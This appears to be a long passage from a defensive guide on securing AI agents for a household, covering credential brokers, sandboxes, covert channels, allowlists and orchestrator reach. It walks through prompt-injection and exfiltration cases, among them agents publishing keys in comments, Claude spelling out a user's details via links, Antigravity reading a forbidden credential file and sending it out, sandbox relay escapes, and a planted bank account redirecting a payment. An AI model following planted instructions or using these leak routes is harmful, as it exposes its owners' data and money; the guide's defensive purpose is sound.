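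Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* also recommends a broker, partly because it gives the owner one place to store keys, restrict destinations and log requests. The main technical difficulty is that programs encrypt most web traffic end to end, so a broker that only forwards it can't read or change the header. One solution is for the broker to decrypt each request, add the key and encrypt it again, which requires the owner to install a certificate in the sandbox so that programs there accept the broker in place of the real site. Even then, some programs accept only the certificate they expect, and others ignore the setting that directs traffic to a broker.

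Anthropic's other solution is a custom tool. The agent asks the tool to fetch the latest version of the project, for example, and a service outside the sandbox adds the credential and contacts GitHub. The owner has to write or install a tool for each service, but nobody has to decrypt anything. The tool can also offer only the operations the job needs, which may be far fewer than the token permits.

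A broker holds every key, so a flaw in it can do serious harm. Ghosh's tests found one such flaw. Within a connection to an approved site, an agent could write a request in an unusual form that named a different site. The broker's check missed the second name, so the broker would have added the real token. Some servers might then have forwarded the request, including the token, to the site the attacker had named. Ghosh fixed this flaw and eight others that automated testing with malformed data had revealed. Six of the nine were in the broker. Nobody has yet tested Tracekit Box against a capable agent told to escape.

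A broker can also expose a key by inserting it in the wrong part of a request. Docker has an experimental option, meant for services that expect keys in unusual places, that replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request to an approved site. If an owner used this option for a GitHub token, a hijacked agent could post the placeholder in a public comment, and the broker would replace it with the real token. Attackers already know how to get agents to post such comments. Van den Hoven describes research from April 2026 in which a malicious title on a pull request, a proposed change to a project, led agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to publish their own keys as comments. Tracekit Box avoids the problem by blocking the placeholder everywhere except in the approved header, at least in traffic that its broker can read. Docker's standard method writes only to the header, and Docker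 recommends it wherever it works.

### Stealing a key and misusing it

An attacker who steals a key can use it from any computer until it expires or the owner revokes it. If a broker holds the key instead, the attacker has to send every request through the hijacked agent, where the owner's limits on destinations still apply and the broker can record each use. The attacker loses access when the sandbox stops. Tracekit Box stops each job after an hour unless the owner chooses otherwise, and closes the job's connections as soon as the stop begins.

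While the agent runs, though, a hijacker can do anything the key permits. An owner can easily overlook this when following Docker's instructions for GitHub, which suggest giving the broker the token the owner already uses on the command line. Such a token normally covers every repository the owner can change. A hijacked agent couldn't learn the token, but it could use it on all 30 repositories. By default, the broker fetches the token again every 55 minutes, but this only renews the broker's copy, and the token itself stays valid.

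Developers use SSH keys to log in to servers and sign their work. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the private keys also stay on the host, but by default any program in the sandbox can ask the host to log in or sign something with them. If a hijacker uses the owner's key to sign a harmful change, the signature will still look genuine after the owner deletes the sandbox.

A hijacked agent can also use its credential to get the attacker a new one. If the agent has a GitHub token with administrative rights over a repository, it could add the attacker's own key to that repository. The attacker could then use the key from anywhere, even after the token expires. Other services create a new key on request and send it back in the reply. Tracekit Box removes the keys it already knows from replies, so it would let a new one through. An agent's credential should therefore not include permission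 to create keys, invite users or change security settings.

Brokers don't protect keys that the owner leaves in the project folder. Developers often keep passwords in a settings file named .env, which they tell their version-control software to ignore. Docker can give the agent a separate copy of a project so that it can't alter the original, but the agent can still read the original folder, including the ignored files. Tracekit Box leaves common types of credential file out of the agent's copy, and won't start if another file contains a key that the owner has given to the broker.

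### Coarse scopes, leftover permissions and password resets

Some services only issue credentials that grant full access. A broker that can read requests may be able to impose a narrower scope, for instance by refusing every request that doesn't concern one repository. Anthropic suggests doing this with a list of permitted addresses, which works well if the address shows what a request will do. But GitHub also has an interface called GraphQL, which uses the same address for reading and changing data, so the broker would have to interpret the contents of each request. Tracekit Box's broker, which Ghosh says controls "who, not what", does not attempt this.

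Permissions also tend to accumulate. An owner who lets the code agent read a second repository for an afternoon is unlikely to remember to withdraw the permission afterwards. NIST lists this accumulation among the reasons narrow access is hard to maintain, and adds that agents may find and use old, forgotten credentials. A default setting can also widen access. When an owner stores a service's key in Docker, every sandbox created afterwards can use it unless the owner assigns it to one. A household that ran all four compartments this way could let its web agent use the code agent's GitHub token without noticing. The household could keep old permissions from piling up by listing what each compartment needs and granting only that whenever it rebuilds a machine.

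It is often hard to know which permissions to grant. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, ask how to set the least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable. The agent could ask its owner whenever it needs more access, but that brings back the careless approvals seen with Claude Code. NIST compares them to a known attack on logins, in which a thief who has someone's password sends repeated confirmation requests until the victim taps "allow". A better compromise is to grant extra access for one task and have it expire automatically.

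Password resets are the most important obstacle for the household because they can turn a harmless-looking permission into a powerful one. The mail agent's token only lets it read email. An attacker who has hijacked the agent visits another service's website, enters the owner's email address and clicks "forgot password". The service emails a reset link. If the mail agent has any way to send data out, it passes the link to the attacker, who sets a new password. The attacker now has full control of an account that the agent's token gives no direct access to, even though every service worked as designed.

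The household can block this route by moving its important accounts to a recovery address that no agent can read. It should also require a second proof of identity that does not arrive by email and that a password reset cannot bypass, such as a physical security key. Alternatively, the household could give the agent its own mailbox and forward only messages from certain senders, such as the school and the landlord, but the agent would then miss a letter from anyone new. No agent should have access to a password manager or an administrator's account at a cloud provider, because either can open other accounts as easily as email can.

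### Standards for agent identity

Public bodies want services to recognise an agent as a separate party, with its own identity and with permissions linked to the person or company it works for. CyberScoop reports that joint guidance from national cybersecurity agencies recommends a cryptographically verified identity and short-lived credentials for each agent. A person should approve actions with serious consequences, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide in advance which actions those are. The agencies admit that security practice has not fully caught up with agents.

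NIST has done much of the work in the United States on applying identity standards to agents. In February 2026, the concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing standards could apply. The candidates include OAuth and SPIFFE. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity, so a service can recognise the program without a stored password. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo (2026) still described the project as planned in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a November talk.

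Guidance on tokens in general is further along. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines for federal agencies and cloud providers on protecting tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover how services should issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). But in August the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

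According to NIST, businesses can already issue short-lived, tightly scoped tokens with today's standards. Newer proposals try to fill the remaining gaps, such as how to narrow permissions when one agent passes work to another, but they have not yet settled on one approach. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two unrelated proposals that were both called AAuth. One now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards group, and the other would extend OAuth. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a third proposal.

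Better identification of agents would let a service give an agent fewer permissions than its owner has, and would help investigators establish which agent did what. The owner could also shut off one agent and leave the others running. But it would not by itself reveal a hijacking, because a hijacked agent presents the same valid identity as before.

Households will probably wait longest, because NIST's project will start with businesses, which have more control over their agents and the systems those agents use. It may turn to individuals later. NIST concedes that a company serving the public may struggle to tell an agent from a human customer, especially if the customer has given the agent a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of looking at ways to give agents credentials tied to their users. For now, a household's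 closest substitute is to open a separate account for each agent and share very little with it.

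## Why should the owner assume that everything the agent sees may leak?

An agent with a read-only token for one mailbox could still leak the mail it reads. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to its author. Such a program can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data. Bad work shows in the results, but a leak usually leaves no sign, so an owner who waits for proof of one may never get it.

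Lampson listed ways the program could leak data. It could save the data in a file that its author can read, or hide it in the bill. It could lock and unlock a file while a second program kept trying to open that file and noted each failure. It could even make the machine busier or less busy while the second program watched how fast the machine ran. Lampson called this last route a covert channel because nobody had intended it for communication. With a suitable code, any effect the program has on the machine, however small, can carry data reliably.

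A program that never calls on any other program cannot leak, but Lampson thought this rule "quite impractical", since even reading a file involves the operating system. An agent usually also has to call a model on a provider's servers. In a 1975 reply to Lampson, Steven Lipner concluded, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, that system designers could close the ordinary routes with little overhead, but could close covert channels only by slowing the system unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit how much data a covert channel could carry, though whether this helps depends on the size of the secret.

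### How many requests it takes to leak a secret

Suppose an access token has 40 characters, each drawn from a set of 64. Each character holds 6 bits, because 64 is 2 to the power of 6, so the token holds 240 bits. Now suppose that a hijacked agent can only open one of two approved pages each second, and that the attacker can see which one it opens. Each request reveals one bit, so the attacker has the whole token after 240 requests, or four minutes.

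Noise only slows this down. If one bit in ten arrived wrong, the agent could send each bit eleven times and the attacker could take the majority. The token would then arrive intact more than nine times in ten, after 2,640 requests, or 44 minutes. The leak is faster if the agent has more pages to choose from. With 64 pages, each request carries a whole character, so the token takes only 40 requests.

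Ayush Paul made Claude leak a user's personal details this way in 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Claude's tool for opening web pages was not supposed to visit addresses that an attacker had made it compose, but it could follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site that asked AI assistants to identify their user by clicking through an alphabetical directory, one letter at a time. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

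At one bit per second, a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the house will be empty next week, takes one second to leak. A page of 3,000 characters takes nearly seven hours, and a one-gigabyte mailbox takes about 250 years. Limiting outgoing data to one megabyte a day would delay the theft of that mailbox by almost three years, but would still let more than 30,000 access tokens leak each day. Limits on volume protect large collections of files but do almost nothing for passwords, keys and short personal facts. A credential broker can protect the keys, but it can't stop the agent from leaking personal facts.

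### The lethal trifecta

Most real attacks have used much simpler routes than covert channels. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to text that a stranger may have written, and a way to send data out. The attacker uses that text to tell the agent what to take and where to send it. This kind of theft fails if any of the three features is missing, but a hijacked agent may still delete files or pay a false invoice.

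| Compartment | Private data | Text from strangers | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | The whole mailbox | Anyone can write to it | Only if the agent can open links, load images or contact other sites |
| Bills | Balances and past payments | Messages attached to incoming payments | A payment to a new payee, with a reference line |
| Code | The project, if it is private | Packages, documentation and bug reports | GitHub and the sites that supply packages |
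| Web | None, unless someone types it in | Every page | Every page |

The code compartment has all three whenever the project is private. The bills compartment also has them if the agent can read messages attached to incoming payments, but the household can close the way out by having the bank accept only payees a person has added. Even the web compartment can contain private data, because a question about the side effects of a particular drug is itself private. Saved memory can also bring private data in. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes how an attacker could get Claude to build a profile of its user from memory and earlier conversations, with no outside tools connected. The web agent should therefore keep no memory of the household.

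It is easy to overlook how data can leave the mail compartment. A read-only token prevents the agent from sending email, but the agent can still send data out by opening a link. Data may also leave when the owner views a message from the agent. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could contain images stored on an attacker's site. When the user opened such a message, the request for the image carried the stolen data to that site.

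Willison considers the agent's ability to send data out the easiest of the three to remove. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts outgoing requests. Planted text may still make an answer wrong, because the mode does not prevent injection, but the attacker has more trouble collecting any data. Willison has less confidence in products that claim to detect about 95% of attacks.

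Detection has improved since then. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts, and none succeeded against the three recent Claude models tested. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and these attempts may not have been independent, since they came from only 72 scenarios. Still, with the best models, theft by planted text alone now looks rare. Willison still worries about a package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing the project. He is not sure that any version of auto mode could stop this, because the command looks routine.

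### Lists of permitted destinations

Few agents can work without any network connection, so many sandboxes use a list of permitted destinations. A proxy, a program outside the sandbox, blocks connections to anywhere else. This prevents the simplest theft, in which the agent uploads files to the attacker's own site. The agent can still upload them to a stranger's account at a permitted service, as happened with Claude Cowork. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had earlier described the same weakness in Claude's tool for running code, and suggested that the sandbox should communicate only with the logged-in user's account. GitHub presents a similar problem because attackers can have projects there too. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the Claude Code manual, warns that permitting a domain as broad as github.com can let data leak.

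Some lists include destinations that should never have been there. In November 2025, researchers at PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page presented as a guide to a piece of business software. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page, collected cloud credentials from the project folder and sent them to webhook.site, which records whatever requests it receives. Antigravity's default list permitted that site. The tool was also supposed to refuse access to the file containing the credentials, but the agent read it with an ordinary command. Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers who registered it received customer data there.

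A proxy can also misjudge where a connection is going. Anthropic states that Claude Code's built-in proxy relies on the site name given by the sandboxed program and does not inspect encrypted traffic. A hostile program may therefore be able to give an approved name and reach another site. Owners who need more certainty can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects requests, though this brings certificate problems. Programming errors can also leave the network open. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, an early version of Anthropic's sandbox software failed to enforce its network limits when the list of approved sites was empty, a setting a cautious owner might choose. Anthropic has since fixed this error.

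Docker's sandboxes had a more serious fault until 30 November 2026. When a developer approved a kit, a kind of add-on, Docker recorded which sites could receive the developer's keys. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that Docker did not check those sites again on later runs. A malicious update to the kit could therefore name a new site, and Docker would send the key there without asking. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic. The logs did not show when Docker had added a key to a request.

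Even a proxy that identifies every destination correctly cannot control what an approved server does next. In October 2026, the security start-up AIR reported such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code. According to *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026), an agent could exploit the way an approved server handles digital certificates to make it contact an attacker's server. The data travelled with that second request, so the sandbox never communicated with the attacker directly. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, and Vercel told the researchers it needed time to fix it.

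Vercel had taken this part of its product seriously. Two months earlier, Tuttle (2026) had warned on the company's site, in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, that attackers could turn a trusted service into a relay. Lagonsin (2026), in *Vercel launches public bounty to test sandbox escape*, reports that the company then set aside up to $1 million for researchers who could break out, in a challenge that included the network firewall. Lampson's note explains why such flaws are hard to eliminate. If a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must be confined too. An agent's owner cannot confine GitHub's servers or those of any other company.

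A good list still blocks most of the easy routes for a leak. The owner can narrow it by permitting a single storage folder instead of a whole cloud service, and can change it as the job proceeds. Tuttle suggests letting the agent download packages during set-up and closing that connection before any generated code runs. The owner should also restrict name lookups, which a computer uses to find a site's network address. A hostile program can put data into the name it looks up, leaking it even if the proxy would have blocked the connection.

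### Leaks that need no attacker

An ordinary session also leaves copies of what the agent read. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* notes that the provider receives the owner's prompts and the files Claude reads whether or not there is a sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company keeps this data from consumer accounts for 30 days, or for five years if the user lets the company use it to improve its models. Anthropic also deletes the data of business customers who use the API within 30 days, unless it must keep the data to meet legal duties or enforce its rules, or the customer controls storage for the service. Some organisations can arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing after the model responds.

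What the agent sees can also remain in session transcripts for years. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session as unencrypted text on the computer where it runs, for 30 days by default. If that computer is the owner's laptop, any program with access to the owner's files can read it. For organisations, Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default of six years for stored transcripts of sessions on users' machines. Using the feedback command uploads the whole conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. Users can also agree to upload a transcript through a separate survey. The software removes keys in formats it recognises before uploading, but sends file contents and the rest of the conversation unchanged.

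NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that long-running sandboxes accumulate old credentials and material from earlier projects, which a later attacker can find. Rebuilding the virtual machine weekly, as NVIDIA suggests, removes the copies inside it, but not those held by the provider or in the owner's backups.

A break-in, a court order or a wrong setting can expose each additional copy of the data, and the owner may not know the copy exists. A copy at a reputable provider is still far less dangerous than one held by a thief, and a household that uses webmail already trusts one company with its email.

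### Choosing what to let in

The owner can begin by listing everything the agent could read, which is often more than the job needs. By default, Claude Code's built-in sandbox stops commands from changing files outside the project folder but lets them read most of the computer. The project folder may also contain forgotten passwords, so Anthropic suggests copying in only the source files the agent needs.

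The owner can then ask how much harm each item would do if it became public. That depends largely on whether the owner could undo the damage. Revoking a stolen token makes it useless, but the owner can't make a leaked diagnosis private again. Information about other people calls for extra caution, because a leak would harm people who had not agreed to the risk. The household might decide as follows.

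| Data | Cost of publication | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| School newsletter | Almost none | Let the mail agent read it |
| Token for one repository | Trouble until the owner revokes it, and possibly harmful code to remove | Leave it with a broker |
| Invoice | Some use to a fraudster | Give the bills agent only the payee, amount and due date |
| Customer records in the software project | Harm to other people | Replace them with invented customers |
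| Medical letter | Lasting, with no remedy | Keep it out of every mailbox an agent can read |

Invented records are often good enough for testing software. Where the agent needs real text, the owner can replace each name with a consistent label, such as "Person A", so the agent can still follow who did what. Tuttle describes a proxy that removes sensitive fields as requests leave the sandbox, which helps prevent accidental leaks. A hostile program could disguise the data to get it past the proxy, so it is safer to remove sensitive details before the agent receives them. The remaining details may still identify someone, much as the OpenClaw agent in AISI's trial inferred who was operating it. The household also has to decide again what to share whenever a result moves between compartments, because a summary of a private letter is still private.

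Before the first run, the owner should write down every credential the agent can use, where to revoke it, and how to rebuild the sandbox from a clean copy. A suspected leak is reason enough to carry out this plan, because in the Docker case even the logs did not show that a key had leaked. Willison advises that any credentials a coding agent can see should belong to test accounts with strict spending limits.

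### Can such an agent still be useful?

Under this procedure, the owner can still give an agent sensitive data when a job requires it, but must accept the consequences of a leak before the agent reads the data. Many jobs need less data than people provide. For example, the bills agent can pay an invoice with three facts from it, and the code agent can find most bugs without seeing real customer data.

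Some jobs, such as summarising years of medical letters, require the sensitive data, but the household can remove another part of the trifecta instead. It could run the agent on selected documents, with no web access and no connection except to the model provider. It could also run the model on its own computer and disconnect the machine during the job. That is close to the total isolation Lampson thought impractical, but it is feasible for a single job whose files are already on the machine. The agent would be unable to look things up, and a model small enough for a home computer may do the work less well.

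The assumption is too strict if an owner treats every leak as equally likely. A thief will not build a covert channel to steal school newsletters, and publishing code from an open-source project does no harm. Anthropic says that not every deployment needs maximum security, and OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, says Lockdown Mode is for people at elevated risk because it makes ChatGPT less useful. For ordinary data, the owner can compare the expected loss with the agent's benefits. If a leak would cost 200 euros and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be 20 cents a year, which is small compared with the value of saving an hour a week. Software that tracks where each piece of data came from may also let owners relax the rule for some tasks.

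Such calculations are less useful for the medical letter or the customer records. Nobody has good figures for how often agents leak data in ordinary use, partly because leaks are hard to notice. Also, no payment would make the information private again.

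## Why does one agent that directs all the containers bring broad access back?

Some tasks involve two of the household's compartments, such as paying a bill that arrived by email or fixing a bug that a customer reported by email. To avoid copying the details across by hand, the owner can add an orchestrator, an agent that gives tasks to the agents in the compartments (the workers) and reads their results.

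Companies have the same reason to add a directing agent. Red Hat (2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in a checkout service and needs performance figures, system logs and internal instructions in the same session. The logs contain customers' card tokens and the performance figures contain nothing personal, yet a single sandbox would hold the credentials for all three sources and treat them alike. Red Hat therefore divides the work among separate agents under a supervisor. Anthropic lets separate Claude Code sessions write to one another, so that one session can pass an answer to another that is waiting for it. The sender passes on only text, never its files or its conversation. This protects the files, but the text can still carry a prompt injection.

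### Calculating an agent's reach

An agent's reach is everything it can read or change, either directly or by getting another agent or service to act. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a formal model of how authority spreads through computer systems, likewise distinguishes what people may do themselves from what they may cause. For instance, a customer of a payment service can cause a bank transfer without access to the bank's systems.

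To calculate an agent's reach, the owner starts with what the agent's own credentials permit. The owner then adds the credentials of every agent that reads its reports or takes tasks from it, then those of every agent that these agents can influence, and so on until there are no more agents to add.

Without an orchestrator, each of the household's four workers has only its own credentials, and a hijacked worker has no way to influence the other three. Suppose the household then connects each worker to an orchestrator that sends it tasks and receives its reports. If an attacker hijacks the web worker, its report can influence the orchestrator, and the orchestrator's tasks can influence the mail, bills and code workers. The same is true starting from any other worker, so the four two-way links open 12 paths between workers, counting each direction separately.

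The number of paths grows much faster than the number of links. With ten workers, ten links to the orchestrator open 90 paths between workers. If the household adds a fifth compartment for its door locks and connects it to the orchestrator, that link opens eight new paths, four to the locks and four from them.

Even if the orchestrator holds no credentials, it can direct its workers to do anything their credentials allow. Its combined access is therefore the same as that of the single agent with every login, which the household rejected at the start. Running the workers in containers, in virtual machines or on separate computers makes no difference, because the orchestrator's messages travel through a channel that the owner opened on purpose.

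Narrow credentials still help, because an orchestrator can't make a worker exceed its scope. The orchestrator's access is therefore the sum of the four narrow scopes, which can be far less than everything the owner could do.

### From a web page to a payment

Suppose a water bill for 84 euros refers customers to the company's website for its bank details. The owner asks the orchestrator to pay it. The mail worker reports the company's name, the amount and the due date, and the orchestrator asks the web worker to find the bank details. An attacker has built a fake version of the company's website, with a notice that the company has changed banks.

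| Step | What happens | Why nothing prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The web worker opens the false page and reports the account number | It may read any public page |
| 2 | The orchestrator plans a payment of 84 euros to that account | Its job is to turn reports into plans |
| 3 | The orchestrator gives the task to the bills worker | It may give tasks to every worker |
| 4 | The bills worker sends the payment order | Its credential covers payments of this size |
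| 5 | The bank pays the attacker | The order carries a valid credential from its own customer |

No agent left its sandbox, stole a key or went beyond its scope. The web worker may not even have been hijacked, since it accurately reported what the page said. A bolder attacker could plant instructions, for example that the assistant must also settle an overdue balance of 900 euros today.

Private data is also at risk. The false page might offer a refund to customers who enter their customer number and paste in the last three letters the company sent them. The orchestrator could get the letters from the mail worker and pass them to the web worker, which would fill in the form. The household had given the web worker no private data and the mail worker no way to send data out, but the orchestrator would complete Willison's lethal trifecta by passing data between them.

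*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a company. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text that asks for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary, and the finance agent pays with a valid credential. The payment service can confirm who is calling, but it can't tell that the request came from a stranger's email.

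They explain the failure by tracing who gave authority for an action separately from where the information behind it came from. In the household's case, authority passed validly from the owner to the orchestrator to the bills worker. But the information was false, and it had passed from the attacker's page to the web worker to the orchestrator. The bank sees only the last step in the chain of authority. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) calls it "authority laundering" when each step in a chain is permitted but the result departs from what the owner wanted.

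### The confused deputy

Programmers knew about this problem long before AI agents existed. They call a program a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a case, with some details changed, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also saved statistics on its own use in a system folder, so the engineers gave it permission to write to that folder, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging notes. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills.

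Hardy found nothing wrong with the code that wrote the notes. It had been correct until the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking the file name would have been a poor fix, because customers had sound reasons to name files in other folders and the system folder contained other sensitive files too. The problem was that the compiler acted for both the customer and the company, with authority from each and "no way to keep them apart". Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose which of two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

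Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. The customer had no capability for the billing file and so couldn't give the compiler one, and the compiler would never need to check a name.

The attacker's web page supplied an account number much as Tymshare's customer supplied a file name, and the bills worker used the household's authority to act on it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Surapani and colleagues point out that agents make this old problem harder. The compiler followed fixed rules, whereas a model's decision varies with the wording of what it reads. The attacker's request also arrives inside an ordinary document instead of as an explicit command, and it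 may pass through several agents, so the agent that acts never sees the original.

Capabilities would fit some of the household's jobs. For example, a list of payees that only a person can extend works much like a capability, because the orchestrator can choose from the list but can't add to it. It is less clear how to write a capability for a task such as "deal with this month's post". Surapani and colleagues found no agent software that enforces Hardy's approach from the person through to the final service, and they describe combining it with tasks in ordinary language as unexplored.

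### What the argument depends on

An orchestrator brings broad access back only if it reads text influenced by untrusted sources, can issue open-ended tasks, and has workers that accept them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two of these conditions for the confused deputy problem among agents: the system must let one agent delegate to another, and the receiving agent must treat the request as legitimate.

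An untrusted source can still shape text after a worker has summarized it. The household's orchestrator never opens a web page or an email, but it reads what its workers write about them, and the web worker's summary repeated the false account number. An attacker could do much less through a worker that could report only a date or a number from one to five.

"Pay 84 euros to this account" is an open-ended task because the orchestrator chooses both the amount and the payee. An orchestrator that could only start one of five fixed jobs, such as paying the water company the amount on the last bill, would have a much smaller reach, even with a link to every worker. Its reach would also be much smaller if the workers checked each task against rules that the household had set. Several designs remove one of these conditions, which makes the system somewhat less useful.

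The list does not include the orchestrator holding a credential or an attacker having full control of the orchestrator. So the owner does not close the path by taking every key away from the orchestrator or by trusting it to act in good faith.

### Why reach is an upper bound

A reach calculation counts a path as open even if influence seldom passes along it. A worker may leave the planted text out of its report, the orchestrator may disregard it, or the bills worker may refuse the task. Reach therefore measures the worst a hijacker could do, and the likelihood of that harm has to be calculated separately.

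Suppose, for illustration, that planted text has a 20% chance of getting through the web worker's report and into the orchestrator's plan, and that the bills worker then has a 50% chance of carrying out the harmful task. One attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If the attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. The table adds a stronger model and compares each case with a single agent that holds every credential, where the attacker has to succeed at only one step.

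| Illustrative case | One attempt | 20 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and workers, 0.2 up and 0.5 down | 10% | 88% |
| Single agent, 0.2 | 20% | 99% |
| Orchestrator and workers, 0.01 up and 0.5 down | 0.5% | 10% |
| Single agent, 0.01 | 1% | 18% |

Repeated attempts against one household are unlikely to be independent, because a trick that fails once will probably fail again against the same model. But the attacker can change the wording or try other households. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, a malicious page tried once against each of a thousand households would succeed against about five.

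Extra layers of agents can make planted text either less or more likely to work. Each layer is another chance for the text to be left out, but each summary also removes some signs that it was planted, such as the web page's strange address, so a later agent may be more likely to trust it. Only measurements can show which effect is larger, and researchers have begun to attack such systems to find out.

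### OpenClaw's Gateway and its workers

The documentation for OpenClaw, the agent program that Microsoft advised people to keep off their everyday computers, describes a design much like the household's. In this design, a central program called the Gateway runs continuously, and OpenClaw treats it as trusted. The Gateway holds the connections to messaging services, the settings, the credentials and the rules on what each agent may do. Agents' commands can run elsewhere, in a container, on another of the owner's machines or on a cloud worker, a rented computer that exists for a single session.

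OpenClaw's *Cloud worker security model* describes how the Gateway sends a coding job to such a machine. The Gateway issues a new credential for the job, valid for ten minutes, and keeps only a scrambled form that a thief could not turn back into the original. The worker uses the credential to connect to the Gateway and can make only the requests on a fixed list. The Gateway then sends the exact set of tools for that turn, and a worker that receives an empty set has no tools. When the agent needs its language model, the Gateway adds the provider's key and forwards the request, as a credential broker would. The saved conversation stays on the Gateway.

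This protects a good deal, because a hostile program that takes over the rented machine finds no key to the model provider, no login for the owner's WhatsApp account and no archive of old conversations. If a replacement takes over the session, the Gateway shuts out the earlier machine. The main exception is the Gateway's shared GitHub token, which the worker receives during each turn. Any program running under the same user on that machine can read the token, and the Gateway can renew it as the work goes on. The token's scope therefore matters as much as it did for the household's code agent. OpenClaw also leaves the owner to restrict the rented machine's internet access.

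According to OpenClaw's *Deployment and host trust*, the one computer that runs the Gateway may also store logins for WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and Slack, keys for model providers, tokens for connected services, and transcripts that can include passwords someone has pasted. OpenClaw's *Cloud Workers* adds that the tools for searching the web, fetching pages, consulting memory and sending messages run on the Gateway even when the agent itself runs on a rented machine. Moving an agent to another computer therefore doesn't take those tools away from it, and the owner has to remove them in the Gateway's rules.

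The orchestrator is the main agent, a language model, not the Gateway. The Gateway is ordinary software that carries out the main agent's permitted requests, applying fixed rules that text on a web page cannot change. In an example from OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools*, the main agent has every tool and no sandbox, while a "family" agent runs in a sandbox and can only read files and reply in its own conversation.

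According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, "every agent can reach every other agent" unless the owner restricts them. The owner can limit this access to a list of agents, but an empty list counts as no restriction, so deleting the last agent on it lets every agent reach every other again. The default was narrower in February 2026, when a session could see only itself and the sessions it had started. Sandboxed sessions still have roughly that limit unless the owner changes it, but sandboxing is off by default.

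If a household sandboxed its four worker agents but not its main agent, it would get almost exactly the arrangement calculated above. The workers couldn't contact one another directly, but the main agent could give tasks to all four and read their answers.

OpenClaw's *Sub-agent announce* explains that when an agent finishes a job, OpenClaw passes its complete final answer to the agent that started the job, with an instruction to review the result, continue any unfinished work and report the outcome. This is sensible when the answer is accurate, but if it contains a false account number, the unfinished work may be a payment to that account. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* explains that agents can by default start further agents down to a depth of five, and that each one sees reports only from those directly below it. The content of a web page read by the lowest agent could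 therefore pass through four intermediate agents' summaries before it reaches the main agent.

OpenClaw labels messages between sessions as coming from another agent, not the user. This gives the receiving model a reason to be cautious, but the model still has to act on the label. The label also identifies only the session that sent the message, not the web page that prompted it. An owner can let one agent send messages to another without letting it see the other's history, but OpenClaw's *Session tools* warns that this "is not isolation from a privileged target's behavior", because the recipient can still disclose data or act on the request. A stricter setting can hold each new message from another agent until a person approves it. Agents can't change this setting, but by default it lets every message through.

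Concentrating access in one agent also makes mistakes in the Gateway more damaging. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes a flaw in a tool that lets an agent change the Gateway's settings. The developers had listed the settings that an agent must not change, but later versions added settings that were missing from the list. A hijacked agent with the tool could make lasting changes to how the Gateway ran commands, used the network or forwarded credentials. The tool was meant only for the owner, so a worker would not normally have it, but a main agent with every tool might.

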